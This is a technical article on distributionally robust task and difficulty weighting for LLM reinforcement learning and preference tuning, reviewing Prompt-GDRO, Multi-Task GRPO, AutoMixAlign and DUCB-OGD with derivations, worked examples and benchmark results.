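A program can check the answers to many mathematics and logic problems, so reinforcement learning on them needs no human comparisons and no learned reward. Developers train reasoning models this way, usually with GRPO. A single run often mixes several kinds of problem, and training on the average reward can leave the model weak on one of them. Two methods from 2026 use worst-case weighting to prevent this. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, group problems by how often the model currently solves them. Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, group them by task. (Ramesh also led the work on Group Robust Preference Optimization.)

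### Prompts that produce no gradient

A prompt gives GRPO no gradient when all the answers to it earn the same reward. When a model solves a prompt with probability $p$ and writes $G$ independent answers, the probability that all are right or all are wrong is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

With eight answers, this is 0.8% for a prompt that the model solves half the time, 43% for one that it solves 90% or 10% of the time, and 92% for one that it solves 99% or 1% of the time.

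*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) estimates how many prompts in Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems, give no gradient, based on how often Llama-3.1-8B solves each one. The estimate is 44% with eight answers per prompt and 17% with 64.

Objective reweighting cannot help with these prompts, because their gradient is zero at any weight. Their share also differs between tasks, so two tasks with equal weights can contribute very different amounts to training. One remedy, tested by Panaganti and colleagues, is to generate more answers to each prompt, which makes a mixture of right and wrong answers more likely. Another, tested by Ramesh and colleagues, is to draw more prompts and discard the ones that give no gradient.

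### Groups based on current difficulty

Panaganti and colleagues trained on about 14,100 mathematics problems without topic or difficulty labels. Each time a problem comes up, their method records whether at least one of eight answers is right. It averages these results over the problem's recent visits and uses the average to place the problem in one of ten bins, from 0–10% to 90–100%. For example, a problem solved on three of its last eight visits (37.5%) belongs in the 30–40% bin. A problem changes bins only when its average crosses a boundary by a set margin, which keeps random variation from moving it back and forth.

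A batch contains 256 problems, so each problem comes up about once every 55 steps, and its bin can lag behind the model's ability. Panaganti and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are noisy early in training.

These groups also differ from those in earlier sections because their membership changes during training. A problem leaves the lowest bin when the model learns to solve it, so training can empty that bin, but the success rate of the problems still in it stays below 10%. The paper's convergence argument assumes fixed bins and a convex loss, and is presented as an idealized picture of the method rather than a guarantee.

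They tested two ways to favour some bins over others:

- Prompt-GDRO changes the loss. It keeps a running average of each bin's loss, in which the newest value counts for 12%, and multiplies the advantages of that bin's answers by $\exp(0.65 \cdot \text{average loss})$, up to a limit of 15. Panaganti and colleagues describe the weights as a sampling distribution, but the method is objective reweighting and does not change which problems come up.
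- Rollout-GDRO changes the number of answers per problem. Each bin gets between 2 and 12, and the average over the batch stays at 4, so the total number of answers does not rise.

Extra answers can make an unusable problem useful. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, the chance of getting both right and wrong answers is 34% with four answers and 72% with twelve.

Extra answers also reduce noise in the gradient. Let $v_b$ be the variance of the gradient from one answer in bin $b$. Panaganti and colleagues show that, for a fixed budget, noise is lowest when the number of answers is proportional to $\sqrt{v_b}$. For example, if two equally common bins have variances 1 and 9 and the average is four answers, the first bin should get two and the second six. The controller in the experiments sets the numbers from the GRPO loss instead of measuring these variances, so the formula explains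 why reallocation can help but doesn't exactly describe the controller.

### Results by model size

The experiments used three sizes of Qwen3, an open family of language models, and six benchmarks, mostly in mathematics. The table shows pass@8 at each run's best checkpoint. Pass@8 is the percentage of test problems on which at least one of eight answers was right.

| Model size | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
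|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4B | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8B | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

The gains are 5 to 7 percentage points, or 9% to 13% relative to GRPO, with no clear trend by model size. Average single-answer accuracy also rose on every benchmark for every model, by widely varying amounts. Rollout-GDRO raised the 1.7B model's accuracy from 50.6% to 64.0% on MATH 500, a set of competition problems, but raised the 8B model's accuracy only from 66.6% to 66.9% on AMC, another competition set.

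These benchmarks measure average performance, and only a small additional test measured accuracy on the worst group. On the MATH benchmark, worst-group accuracy was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with ordinary group DRO and 39.6% with Prompt-GDRO. Ordinary group DRO concentrated its weight on about 12 groups, compared with about 24 for Prompt-GDRO.

Panaganti and colleagues never combined Prompt-GDRO and Rollout-GDRO. They report that the methods' bookkeeping slows training. On the 4B model, the stage that computes advantages took 0.043 seconds per step with GRPO, 0.355 with Prompt-GDRO and 0.446 with Rollout-GDRO.

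### Why the GRPO loss cannot rank tasks

Group DRO assumes that a high loss means poor performance. Ramesh and colleagues point out that this assumption fails for GRPO. Suppose a model solves every arithmetic problem and no logic puzzles. The advantages are zero on both tasks, so the GRPO loss is too, and an update based on that loss would give the two tasks equal weight.

The problem also affects prompts with both right and wrong answers, because the advantages on a prompt always sum to zero. Until the policy changes, the GRPO loss is their negative average, apart from any KL penalty, so it is zero for every prompt. The gradient on these mixed prompts is not zero, because each advantage multiplies the gradient of a different answer's log-probability. The loss can therefore train the model, but its value does not measure how well the model performs.

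This objection applies to Prompt-GDRO, whose weights come from the same loss plus a small KL penalty. Differences in loss between its bins must come from that penalty and from changes in the policy after it generated the answers. The method also divides each bin's loss by the bin's share of the batch, which magnifies these differences for rare bins.

Late in training, Prompt-GDRO put most of its weight on problems for which the model had produced a correct answer on 60% to 90% of recent visits. Panaganti and colleagues call this range the "reasoning frontier", where the model can learn most. Training there is reasonable, since a problem gives no gradient when all the model's answers are wrong. But a method that targeted the worst bin would have favoured problems the model almost never solves, so the benchmark gains are better evidence for a difficulty curriculum than for worst-case weighting.

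### From average reward to a limit on the gap

Multi-Task GRPO sets its task weights using each task's average reward, which distinguishes success from failure. The policy still learns from GRPO advantages.

Ramesh and colleagues start from a goal with two parts. The policy should have a high average reward over the $K$ tasks, and no two tasks should differ in reward by more than $\varepsilon$. With $J_k(\theta)$ for the expected reward on task $k$ and $q_k$ for its weight, they replace the strict limit with a penalty:

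$$\max_\theta \min_q\; \sum_k q_k J_k(\theta) + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\sum_k \left|q_k - \frac{1}{K}\right|$$

The last term is $\varepsilon$ times the total weight moved away from equal shares. For a fixed policy, moving weight from a strong task to a weak one lowers the objective only if their rewards differ by more than $\varepsilon$. For example, three tasks might have rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3.

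| Allowed gap $\varepsilon$ | Weight on reward 0.9 | Weight on reward 0.6 | Weight on reward 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 0.7 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

At $\varepsilon = 0$, this is the ordinary worst-task objective. At $\varepsilon = 0.7$, all the gaps are within the limit, so the method maximizes the average reward.

### Weights that collapse onto one task

Ramesh and colleagues first tried the strict version. They write the weights as a softmax of adjustable scores $\xi_k$, and change each score after every step by

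$$\xi_k^{\text{new}} = \xi_k - \beta\, q_k\Big(J_k - \sum_j q_j J_j\Big)$$

where $\beta$ is a step size. The sum is the current weighted average reward. Tasks below it gain weight and tasks above it lose weight. With equal weights, rewards of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, and a step size of 1, the new weights are 0.301, 0.344 and 0.355.

These small changes compound. In a run with three tasks, the weight of the worst task soon approached one and stayed there until another task became worse, and then the weight shifted to that task. Countdown, an arithmetic task that was fairly easy for the model, had almost no weight after the early steps, so the model had little chance to improve on it.

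The factor $q_k$ in the update can prolong such a collapse. When a task falls 0.2 below the average, its score rises by only $0.002\beta$ if its weight is 0.01, compared with $0.1\beta$ if its weight is 0.5. The exponentiated-gradient update has no such factor. However, the experiments used AdamW to update the scores. This optimizer rescales each step by the size of recent gradients, so the effect was probably weaker than the formula suggests.

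### Giving weight to tasks that have stalled

Multi-Task GRPO does not use the penalty on the gap to prevent collapse. It replaces the reward in the weight update with

$$s_k = I_k + \lambda J_k$$

where $I_k$ is the change in task $k$'s GRPO objective after the latest policy update and $\lambda$ is the trade-off parameter. Tasks with a low $s_k$ gain weight. A large $\lambda$ directs training to the task with the lowest reward, and a small $\lambda$ directs it to tasks that have stopped improving. Thus a higher $\lambda$ makes training more focused on the worst task, while a higher $\varepsilon$ makes it less so.

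| Task | Reward | Improvement | $s_k$ at $\lambda = 0.2$ | $s_k$ at $\lambda = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and stalled | 0.8 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| Weak and improving | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Weak and stalled | 0.3 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.36 |

When all tasks start with equal weights, the weak, stalled task gains the most weight at both settings, 0.2 and 1.2. The weak task that is already improving loses weight at 0.2 but gains weight at 1.2.

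Although the objective cannot rank tasks, a change in it can measure improvement, because the change is positive when an update has made the better answers to a prompt more likely relative to the worse ones. For prompts that produce no gradient, however, the improvement is zero whether the model always succeeds or always fails, so only the reward term distinguishes the two cases.

### Restoring the task proportions

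Multi-Task GRPO's weights determine how many prompts each task contributes to a batch. Sampling prompts in those proportions is not enough if many of them give no gradient.

In ARC, the model infers a rule from three examples and applies it to a fourth. Zebra consists of logic puzzles about who owns what. Suppose a batch should contain 100 useful prompts, with weights of 0.6 for ARC and 0.4 for Zebra, and that 75% of ARC prompts and 20% of Zebra prompts give no gradient.

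| Procedure | Prompts drawn (ARC / Zebra) | Useful prompts (ARC / Zebra) | ARC's share of useful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw once by weight | 60 / 40 | 15 / 32 | 32% |
| Draw by weight until 100 are useful | 128 / 85 | 32 / 68 | 32% |
| Draw until each task meets its target | 240 / 50 | 60 / 40 | 60% |

The second procedure resembles DAPO, a variant of GRPO that filters out prompts with no gradient and draws replacements. This fills the batch, but ARC's share stays at 32%. The ratio-preserving sampler in Multi-Task GRPO sets a separate target for each task, as in the third row, and keeps drawing until it meets them all or reaches a round limit.

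To avoid many rounds, the sampler estimates the fraction $\rho_k$ of each task's prompts that will give no gradient and multiplies the task's weight by $1/(1-\rho_k)$, up to a maximum of five. In the example, the factors are 4 for ARC and 1.25 for Zebra, which changes the drawing probabilities to 83% and 17%. The sampler first draws three times as many prompts as it needs, which is 300 here. About 248 are from ARC and 52 from Zebra, and they yield about 62 and 41 useful prompts, so one round is usually enough or nearly enough. Without the adjustment, 300 draws would yield only 45 useful ARC prompts.

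### A weighted loss in the derivation, sampling in the algorithm

Ramesh and colleagues derive the weight update by looking for a change in the policy that helps the tasks with the most weight. For a direction $d$, the improvement on task $k$ is roughly proportional to the inner product $\langle \nabla J_{\text{GRPO},k}, d\rangle$. They choose $d$ and the weights together:

$$\max_d \min_q\; \sum_k q_k \langle \nabla J_{\text{GRPO},k}, d\rangle - \frac{1}{2}\|d\|^2 + \lambda\sum_k q_k J_k$$

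The squared length keeps the step small enough for the approximation to hold. Setting the derivative with respect to $d$ to zero gives

$$d = \sum_k q_k \nabla J_{\text{GRPO},k}$$

This is objective reweighting. Substituting it back and differentiating with respect to $q_k$ gives $\langle \nabla J_{\text{GRPO},k}, d\rangle + \lambda J_k$. The measured improvement $I_k$ replaces the inner product, which avoids computing a separate gradient for every task. The difference in scale becomes part of $\lambda$.

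The final algorithm uses adaptive sampling instead, with an ordinary, unweighted GRPO step on each batch. The two would have the same expected gradient if the sampler kept every prompt, but it discards those that give no gradient. If a fraction $a_k$ of task $k$'s prompts are useful and their average gradient is $h_k$, then

$$\text{weighted loss: } \sum_k q_k a_k h_k \qquad\qquad \text{ratio-preserving sampler: } \sum_k q_k h_k$$

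In the two-task example, the weighted loss multiplies the average useful gradient by 0.15 for ARC and 0.32 for Zebra, the same 32% to 68% split as before. The sampler multiplies it by 0.6 for ARC and 0.4 for Zebra, which are 4 and 1.25 times the multipliers from the derivation.

Ramesh and colleagues see this as making the weights take effect as intended. One can also see it as a second set of weights, which favours tasks with many unusable prompts, both those the model almost always fails and those it has nearly mastered. The derivation does not cover this second set.

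### Three tasks, nine tasks and larger models

The first two experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B. The three-task experiment used medium versions of Countdown, Zebra and ARC, and the nine-task experiment used easy, medium and hard versions of each. A third experiment trained a 7B model from the same family on MATH, ARC and SciKnowEval, a set of science questions. The table shows percent accuracy on the worst task, with the best setting of $\lambda$ for Multi-Task GRPO.

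| Experiment | GRPO | DAPO | Multi-Task GRPO | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three tasks, 3B | 30.3 | 52.6 | 58.8 | 0.25 |
| Nine tasks, 3B | about 30 | about 40 | 46.3 | 1.2 |
| Mathematics, ARC and science, 7B | 15.0 | 25.0 | 37.6 | 0.2 |

On the 3B model, Multi-Task GRPO beat GRPO by 28 points with three tasks and by 16 with nine, and it beat DAPO by about 6 points in both cases. DAPO is the fairer comparison because it also discards prompts that produce no gradient. On the 7B model, Multi-Task GRPO beat DAPO by 12.6 points.

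In the three-task run, the model was better at Zebra than at Countdown at first, but after about 50 steps it was better at Countdown. Multi-Task GRPO then moved weight to Zebra, while DAPO continued to favour Countdown even after accuracy on that task was high. Multi-Task GRPO also had higher average accuracy than the baselines, which can happen when the strong task has little room left to improve and the weak ones have a lot.

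In the nine-task run, concentrating more on the worst task by raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1.2 increased worst-task accuracy but lowered average accuracy. At 1.2, the gains were mostly on the hard Zebra puzzles, the weakest task. At 0.1, the model did worse than DAPO on easy tasks and better on hard ones, and its average relative improvement per task was the highest of any setting. The three-task run showed the same trade-off on a smaller scale, with higher worst-task accuracy at 0.25 and higher average accuracy at 0.2.

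The useful range of $\lambda$ also changed between experiments, so a developer would probably have to tune it for each mixture.

Ramesh and colleagues also trained on the three task families one at a time, for 240 steps each, in two different orders and with both GRPO and DAPO. The best combination of order and algorithm reached 41.1% on the worst of the nine tasks, compared with 46.3% for Multi-Task GRPO. Accuracy on earlier families fell after training moved on, and the results depended on the order.

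The team also trained OLMo-3 7B, another open model, on science questions from four fields. Multi-Task GRPO reached 45.8% on the worst field, higher than every baseline. The comparison uses each method's best training step for the worst field, because several baselines peaked and then got worse.

### Training time

Drawing more prompts makes each step slower. In the three-task experiment, a step took an average of 727 seconds with Multi-Task GRPO, about 10% longer than the 659 seconds with DAPO. GRPO completed 720 steps in 80 hours, or about 400 seconds per step. Comparing methods after the same number of steps therefore favours those that draw extra prompts, so it is better to compare them after the same elapsed time.

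| Three tasks, 3B | GRPO | DAPO | Multi-Task GRPO, $\lambda = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-task accuracy after 80 hours | 34.5% | 43.2% | 53.6% |
| Average accuracy after 80 hours | 53.7% | 59.4% | 60.6% |
| Hours to reach 40% on the worst task | not reached in 80 | 49.2 | 17.6 |
| Hours to reach 50% on the worst task | not reached in 80 | 98.0 | 38.6 |

The time saved was similar on the 7B model. Multi-Task GRPO reached 25% on the worst task after 5.5 hours, while DAPO needed 13.3 hours.

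### Gains from sampling and gains from weighting

Ramesh and colleagues also tested the parts of their method separately on the three tasks. Adaptive weights without the ratio-preserving sampler raised worst-task accuracy from GRPO's 30.3% to 41.9%, but lowered average accuracy from 52.0% to 43.9%. In this run, ARC had an average weight of about 0.80 but made up only about 45% of the useful prompts.

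The sampler with fixed equal weights reached 54.6% on the worst task and 68.9% on average, compared with 52.6% and 65.2% for DAPO, even though it doesn't target the worst task. Its worst-task accuracy was about 24 points higher than GRPO's, while the full method's was 28 points higher. Adding adaptive weights raised worst-task accuracy by another 4.2 points, to 58.8%.

This last gain is uncertain. Each task has 200 test problems, so if the model answers each one once, an accuracy near 55% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. GRPO's worst-task accuracy on the same three tasks also differs between the timing comparison (34.5%) and the ablation (30.3%). The larger gains over GRPO are well above this uncertainty, but they come mostly from discarding useless prompts and keeping the tasks in balance.

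Another ablation kept the filtering and redrawing but removed the separate targets for each task. To compensate, the method raised ARC's average weight from 0.43 to 0.63, but ARC's share of the batch still fell from 0.43 to 0.36, and accuracy on ARC dropped from 64.8% to 62.4%.

A simpler, reward-only alternative to the improvement signal adds a term $\eta\xi_k$ to the gradient of the weight update, which pulls the scores back toward zero and the weights toward equal shares. With three tasks and $\eta = 0.01$, this version had similar worst-task accuracy to the improvement-aware one and higher average accuracy, mostly because it did better on Countdown. With nine tasks, the same $\eta$ brought worst-task accuracy below DAPO's. With $\eta = 0.0005$, the reward-only version beat the baselines but not the improvement-aware version at $\lambda = 0.9$ or 1.2. The evidence that improvement is worth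 measuring therefore comes mainly from the nine-task experiment.

### Formatting rewards and tasks that cannot improve

The definition of a useful prompt also matters. On the 3B model, a correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer in the right format earned 0.1, and anything else earned 0. The three-task experiment discarded prompts whose answers were all correct or all wrong, while the nine-task experiment kept prompts even when their answers differed only in format.

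GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so these small differences can have a large effect. Rewards of 0.1, 0, 0 and 0 give the same advantages as rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. So a prompt the model never solves can still count toward its task's target and produce a full-sized update that teaches only formatting.

Multi-Task GRPO also has no equivalent of excess loss. Low reward and lack of improvement both raise a task's weight, so a task with many mistakes in its answer key could keep gaining weight after the model had learned all it could from it.

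A task that is far too hard for the model causes a similar problem. If 98% of its prompts give no gradient, the sampler has to try about 50 prompts to find a useful one, or 3,600 answers at the 72 per prompt used in the three-task experiment. When the sampler reaches its limit on rounds, the search ends, but the batch then contains less of that task than its weight requires.

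## Choosing which data source to train on next

Post-training is everything after pretraining. It starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, and continues with preference tuning and reinforcement learning. At each stage, developers mix datasets meant for different abilities and must decide how much of each to use. Two methods, AutoMixAlign and DUCB-OGD, make this decision during training with a worst-case objective. AutoMixAlign first trains a separate model on each dataset to find out how low the loss on that dataset can go. DUCB-OGD doesn't train these separate models and uses only the losses already computed during training.

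### Targets from specialist models

*AutoMixAlign* (Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues, 2025) uses DPO to tune one model on several preference datasets, each for one task. It first tunes a copy of the starting model on each dataset alone. The loss of this specialist on each example in its dataset then serves as a target for the final model, the generalist.

Let $D_i$ be the dataset for task $i$, $\theta_i$ the parameters of its specialist, and $\ell(\theta,z)$ the DPO loss on example $z$. The objective is

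$$\min_\theta \max_i \; \frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{z\in D_i}\max\{\ell(\theta,z)-\ell(\theta_i,z),\,0\}$$

The term in the sum is the clipped excess loss, which DoReMi computes for each token and AutoMixAlign for each example. Clipping the average excess loss over a whole task would be closer to the original goal of matching each specialist, but it would bias gradients from small batches. Clipping each example's excess loss avoids this bias and gives an upper bound on the clipped task average.

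DoReMi uses the clipped loss only to set its weights. AutoMixAlign also trains the generalist model on the clipped loss, so an example contributes no gradient once its loss falls to the target.

The targets matter from the first step, because every DPO loss starts at about 0.69 and the tasks can't yet be ranked by raw loss. If one specialist reaches a loss of 0.59 on its dataset and another reaches 0.39, the second task has more room for improvement.

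However, these targets may be too low. Each specialist trains on its dataset for up to three epochs, and its losses are measured on the same examples. If it memorizes wrong labels, those labels look learnable, and the generalist can meet the targets only by memorizing them too.

### Two updates for the task weights

The reweighting version, AMA-R, samples all tasks equally and applies the exponentiated-gradient update to the task weights $q_i$, using each task's average clipped excess loss in the batch. It then blends these weights with equal weights to get $\alpha_i = 0.9\,q_i + 0.1/k$, where $k$ is the number of tasks, and multiplies each task's loss by $\alpha_i$. With two tasks, a step size of 1 and excess losses of 0.1 and 0.3, equal weights become 0.450 and 0.550 after the update, then 0.455 and 0.545 after blending.

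The sampling version, AMA-S, draws each example from task $i$ with probability $\alpha_i$ and weights all examples in the batch equally. It updates $q_i$ with EXP3, a bandit rule that uses feedback only from the option it picks.

EXP3 divides each observed loss by the probability of picking that task and records zero for the tasks it didn't pick. A task with a loss of 0.3 gets a value of 3 in one round out of ten if its probability is 0.1, or 0.333 in nine rounds out of ten if its probability is 0.9. Both average 0.3 per round. Without this correction, a task could gain weight just because the learner picked it often.

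AMA-S differs from textbook EXP3 because each batch contains 256 examples instead of one option. Its update is

$$q_i^{\text{new}} \;\propto\; q_i \exp\!\left(\frac{E_i}{q_i}\right)$$

where $E_i$ is the average clipped excess loss of task $i$ in the batch. Blending guarantees each of two tasks at least a 5% share, about 13 examples, so nearly every batch contains both. The averages $E_i$ are then fair estimates already, and dividing by $q_i$ has a different effect, which is to slow the growth of large weights.

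If the excess losses stayed at 0.1 and 0.3, this update would settle at weights of 0.25 and 0.75, where $E_i/q_i$ is the same for both tasks. The exponentiated-gradient update would keep moving the weights toward 0 and 1. AMA-S as run in the experiments therefore weights tasks in proportion to their excess loss instead of training only on the worst one.

### The convergence result

Corrado and colleagues rely on Sagawa and colleagues' convergence proof for group DRO to cover AMA-R, but they give a new proof for AMA-S. The new proof treats training as a game between one player who picks the task probabilities and another who picks the model. In each round, the player who picks the model sees a single task drawn with those probabilities.

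The theorem applies to plain losses of at most 1 and a model player with low regret, which gradient descent has when the loss is convex. Under these conditions, the worst task's average loss over $T$ rounds is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible worst-case loss, where $\epsilon$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$.

The proof does not fully support this conclusion, because it always splits half of the sampling probability equally among the tasks. Suppose two tasks have losses of $0.5+0.1\theta$ and $0.9-0.9\theta$, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The best worst-case loss is 0.54, at $\theta=0.4$, and reaching it requires 90% of the samples to come from the first task. Under the equal split, the first task can get at most 75%. Training then drives $\theta$ to 1, where the first task's loss is 0.6, and more rounds don't bring the worst-case loss closer to 0.54.

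Shrinking the equal share during training would remove this obstacle. The experiments instead fix it at 10% rather than 50%, so the first task in this example could receive up to 95% of the samples.

### Helpfulness, coding and harmlessness

The experiments started from Zephyr 7B, a language model that had been through supervised fine-tuning only. The preference data came from Chatbot Arena or UltraFeedback for helpfulness, CodeUltraFeedback for coding, and SafeRLHF for harmlessness. The benchmarks IFEval and AlpacaEval measured helpfulness, MBPP and HumanEval measured coding, and Toxigen measured the percentage of non-toxic answers.

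The table shows the average benchmark score in percent. "Pooled data" means ordinary DPO on all the datasets combined, and "averaged specialists" means merging the specialist models by averaging their parameters.

| Method | Helpfulness and coding | Helpfulness and harmlessness | All three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 36.08 | 31.85 | 39.18 |
| Pooled data | 35.14 | 49.37 | 50.95 |
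| Equal sampling | 35.47 | 53.21 | 44.96 |
| Averaged specialists | 39.43 | 50.51 | 51.50 |
| AMA-R | 41.75 | 53.50 | 54.38 |
| AMA-S | 40.19 | 53.81 | 53.18 |

The headline gain of 9.42% is AMA-R's lead over equal sampling, in percentage points, on all three tasks. Pooling the data was the stronger baseline there, and AMA-R beat it by 3.43 points. With helpfulness and harmlessness alone, the better version of AutoMixAlign beat equal sampling by only 0.6 points.

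Two coding benchmarks, MBPP and HumanEval, account for 8.9 points of the 9.42-point difference. Equal sampling lowered the MBPP score from the starting model's 49.90% to 27.70%, while AMA-R raised it to 54.32%. HumanEval showed a similar pattern.

AMA-R also came close to its goal of matching the specialists. On the three-task mixture, it beat the Chatbot Arena specialist on both helpfulness benchmarks and the coding specialist on MBPP. It trailed the coding specialist by 1.8 points on HumanEval and the harmlessness specialist by 4.1 points on Toxigen.

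Merging with uneven weights did better than plain averaging in one case. A merged model with 75% of the weight on the Chatbot Arena specialist and 25% on the coding specialist had an average score of 40.43%, slightly above AMA-S, but it scored lower on MBPP than the starting model. On the other two mixtures, both versions of AutoMixAlign beat every merged model. Corrado and colleagues evaluated only one model per method and mixture, so differences of about a point could be due to chance.

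### Clipping and adaptive sampling

Tests on the three-task mixture help separate the effect of the changing weights from the effect of the clipped loss. The table shows average scores with sampling for the four combinations.

| | Ordinary DPO loss | Clipped excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sampling | 44.96 | 52.05 |
| Adaptive sampling | 51.42 | 53.18 |

Clipping alone raised the score by 7.1 points and adaptive sampling alone by 6.5, but the two together raised it by only 8.2. The gains overlap because both methods reduce training on a dataset the model has already learned. With adaptive sampling and no clipping, the model's loss on the coding data fell below the specialist's within half an epoch, and its MBPP score ended below the starting model's. Corrado and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which clipping limits by stopping training once the loss reaches the specialist's.

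Most of AMA-S's gain over equal sampling therefore doesn't require worst-case weights, although it still requires the specialists. Fixing the probabilities at their average over an AMA-S run, as DoReMi would, gave 50.70%, worse than equal sampling with clipping. For the reweighting version, fixed average weights reached 54.09%, almost the same as the 54.38% with changing weights.

Training the specialists doubles the number of training steps. Each example belongs to only one specialist's dataset, so the specialists together need as many updates as the generalist, however many tasks there are. They can train in parallel, and a developer who adds a dataset needs to train only one new specialist. Corrado and colleagues argue that the total is still less than developers usually use to try out different mixtures.

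### Loss estimates that fade

*Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (Zang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces DUCB-OGD, which avoids this extra training. A discounted upper-confidence-bound rule (DUCB) picks the data source, and online gradient descent (OGD) updates the model on it. The method builds on *Adaptive Data Collection for Robust Learning Across Multiple Distributions* (Zang, Turkcan and colleagues, 2025), which also used upper confidence bounds but kept its loss estimates current by repeatedly evaluating the model on old samples. Those evaluations take longer as the samples accumulate.

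DUCB-OGD measures only the loss on the current batch. Because the model keeps changing, the last measured loss on a source becomes less reliable with every step spent on other sources. The method therefore gives a loss measured $a$ steps ago a weight of $\beta^a$, where $\beta$ is slightly below 1. For source $i$, these weights sum to the effective sample size $N_i$, and the weighted average of the losses is the estimate $\hat L_i$. At $\beta=0.98$, a measurement loses half its weight in about 34 steps.

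After trying each source once, the method picks the source with the largest value of

$$\hat L_i + \frac{b}{\sqrt{N_i}}$$

The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, and $b$ depends on the range of the losses and on how much the user wants to explore. When the method picks a source, $N_i$ becomes $\beta N_i + 1$. Otherwise $N_i$ shrinks to $\beta N_i$, which raises the bonus but leaves the estimate $\hat L_i$ the same, because all its weights shrink by the same factor.

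The next example uses $\beta=0.8$ and $b=0.2$ to make the changes easy to see. Both sources start with $N_i=2$, and the losses measured on code in the first two steps are 0.58 and 0.57.

| Step | Code: estimate + bonus | Science: estimate + bonus | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 + 0.141 = 0.741 | 0.550 + 0.141 = 0.691 | Code |
| 2 | 0.592 + 0.124 = 0.716 | 0.550 + 0.158 = 0.708 | Code |
| 3 | 0.585 + 0.114 = 0.699 | 0.550 + 0.177 = 0.727 | Science |

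At step 3, the method chooses science again, even though code still has the higher estimated loss, because the science estimate is two steps old and a fresh batch will show whether it still holds.

Training a large batch on a single source could make the model forget the others, so the experiments modify the rule by adding random variation to the bonus. Each source then has a probability of being chosen, and one batch can mix several sources. The researchers also smooth the losses and sample more evenly early in training, when the estimates are noisiest.

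Without specialists, DUCB-OGD has to use raw loss, or raw reward in reinforcement learning. Like Multi-Task GRPO, it therefore does not correct for sources with noisy labels.

### The worst average and the average worst

Two sources can each have an acceptable average loss over a training run even though at every step one of them is doing badly. For example, if their losses are $\theta$ and $1-\theta$ and training makes $\theta$ alternate between 0 and 1, each source's loss averages 1/2, but at every step one source has a loss of 1.

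| Step | First source's loss | Second source's loss | Worst loss at that step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The best possible worst-case loss is 0.5, at $\theta=0.5$. Each source's loss also averages 0.5 over training, so this run is optimal by the measure used in guarantees like the one for AMA-S, which is the worst source's average loss. But if training stops at any of these steps, the model fails completely on one source.

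Dynamic regret measures this failure. It adds up the worst loss at every step and subtracts the loss that the best fixed parameters would have had:

$$R = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_i L_i(\theta_t) \;-\; T\min_\theta\max_i L_i(\theta)$$

In this example, dynamic regret is 0.5 per step. The other measure, which Zang and colleagues call pseudo-regret, sums over the steps before taking the maximum over sources, and is zero here. Pseudo-regret never exceeds dynamic regret, because the worst source at each step has at least as high a loss as any single source chosen for the whole run.

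A low pseudo-regret ensures good average parameters when the losses are convex. In the example, the average of $\theta$ is 0.5, which is optimal. Language model developers usually keep a checkpoint from late in training instead of averaging all of them, so they have more reason to care about the worst loss at individual steps.

### The regret bound

Zang and colleagues prove that, with $K$ sources and $T$ steps, the expected dynamic regret of DUCB-OGD grows no faster than $K^{1/4}T^{3/4}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound on average regret per step therefore shrinks as $(K/T)^{1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many steps. Known bounds on pseudo-regret grow as $\sqrt{KT}$, so halving the per-step bound takes only four times as many.

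The proof splits the regret into two parts. One compares the model's losses on the chosen sources with those of the optimal parameters, and the other compares the worst source's loss at each step with the chosen source's loss. A high learning rate $\eta$ makes the loss estimates go out of date faster, while a low one slows the model's progress. The bound on the total is of order

$$\frac{1}{\eta} + \eta T + \eta^{1/3}K^{1/3}T$$

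and the best choice is $\eta = K^{-1/4}T^{-3/4}$. Standard analyses of gradient descent use a rate proportional to $T^{-1/2}$. Over 10,000 steps, these powers of $T$ are 0.001 and 0.01, so tracking the worst source requires much smaller steps in theory.

The theorem assumes that every source's loss is convex in the model's parameters, that losses and gradients are bounded, and that every batch uses new examples. Zang and colleagues concede that the guarantee does not cover non-convex losses, which include those of the language models they train.

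They also give a lower bound of the same order for methods that receive the same feedback. But the bound applies to the sum of the two parts, which can be larger than the dynamic regret, so a method with a better rate for the worst loss itself may still exist.

### How often the worst source changes

Dynamic regret is worth tracking only if the worst source changes during real training. Zang and colleagues counted these changes in their experiments after smoothing out short-term noise. They defined the worst source as the one with the highest loss for supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and the one with the lowest reward for GRPO.

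| Training | Mean changes per 1,000 steps | Range across experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 41 | 3 to 124 |
| DPO | 31 | 13 to 53 |
| GRPO | 20 | 0 to 32 |

The DPO mean corresponds to a change in the worst source about every 32 steps, while in at least one GRPO run the worst source never changed. These counts don't measure how much the changes matter, because two sources with almost equal losses can repeatedly alternate as the worst with little effect. Successful worst-case training should produce such changes, since it brings the losses closer together.

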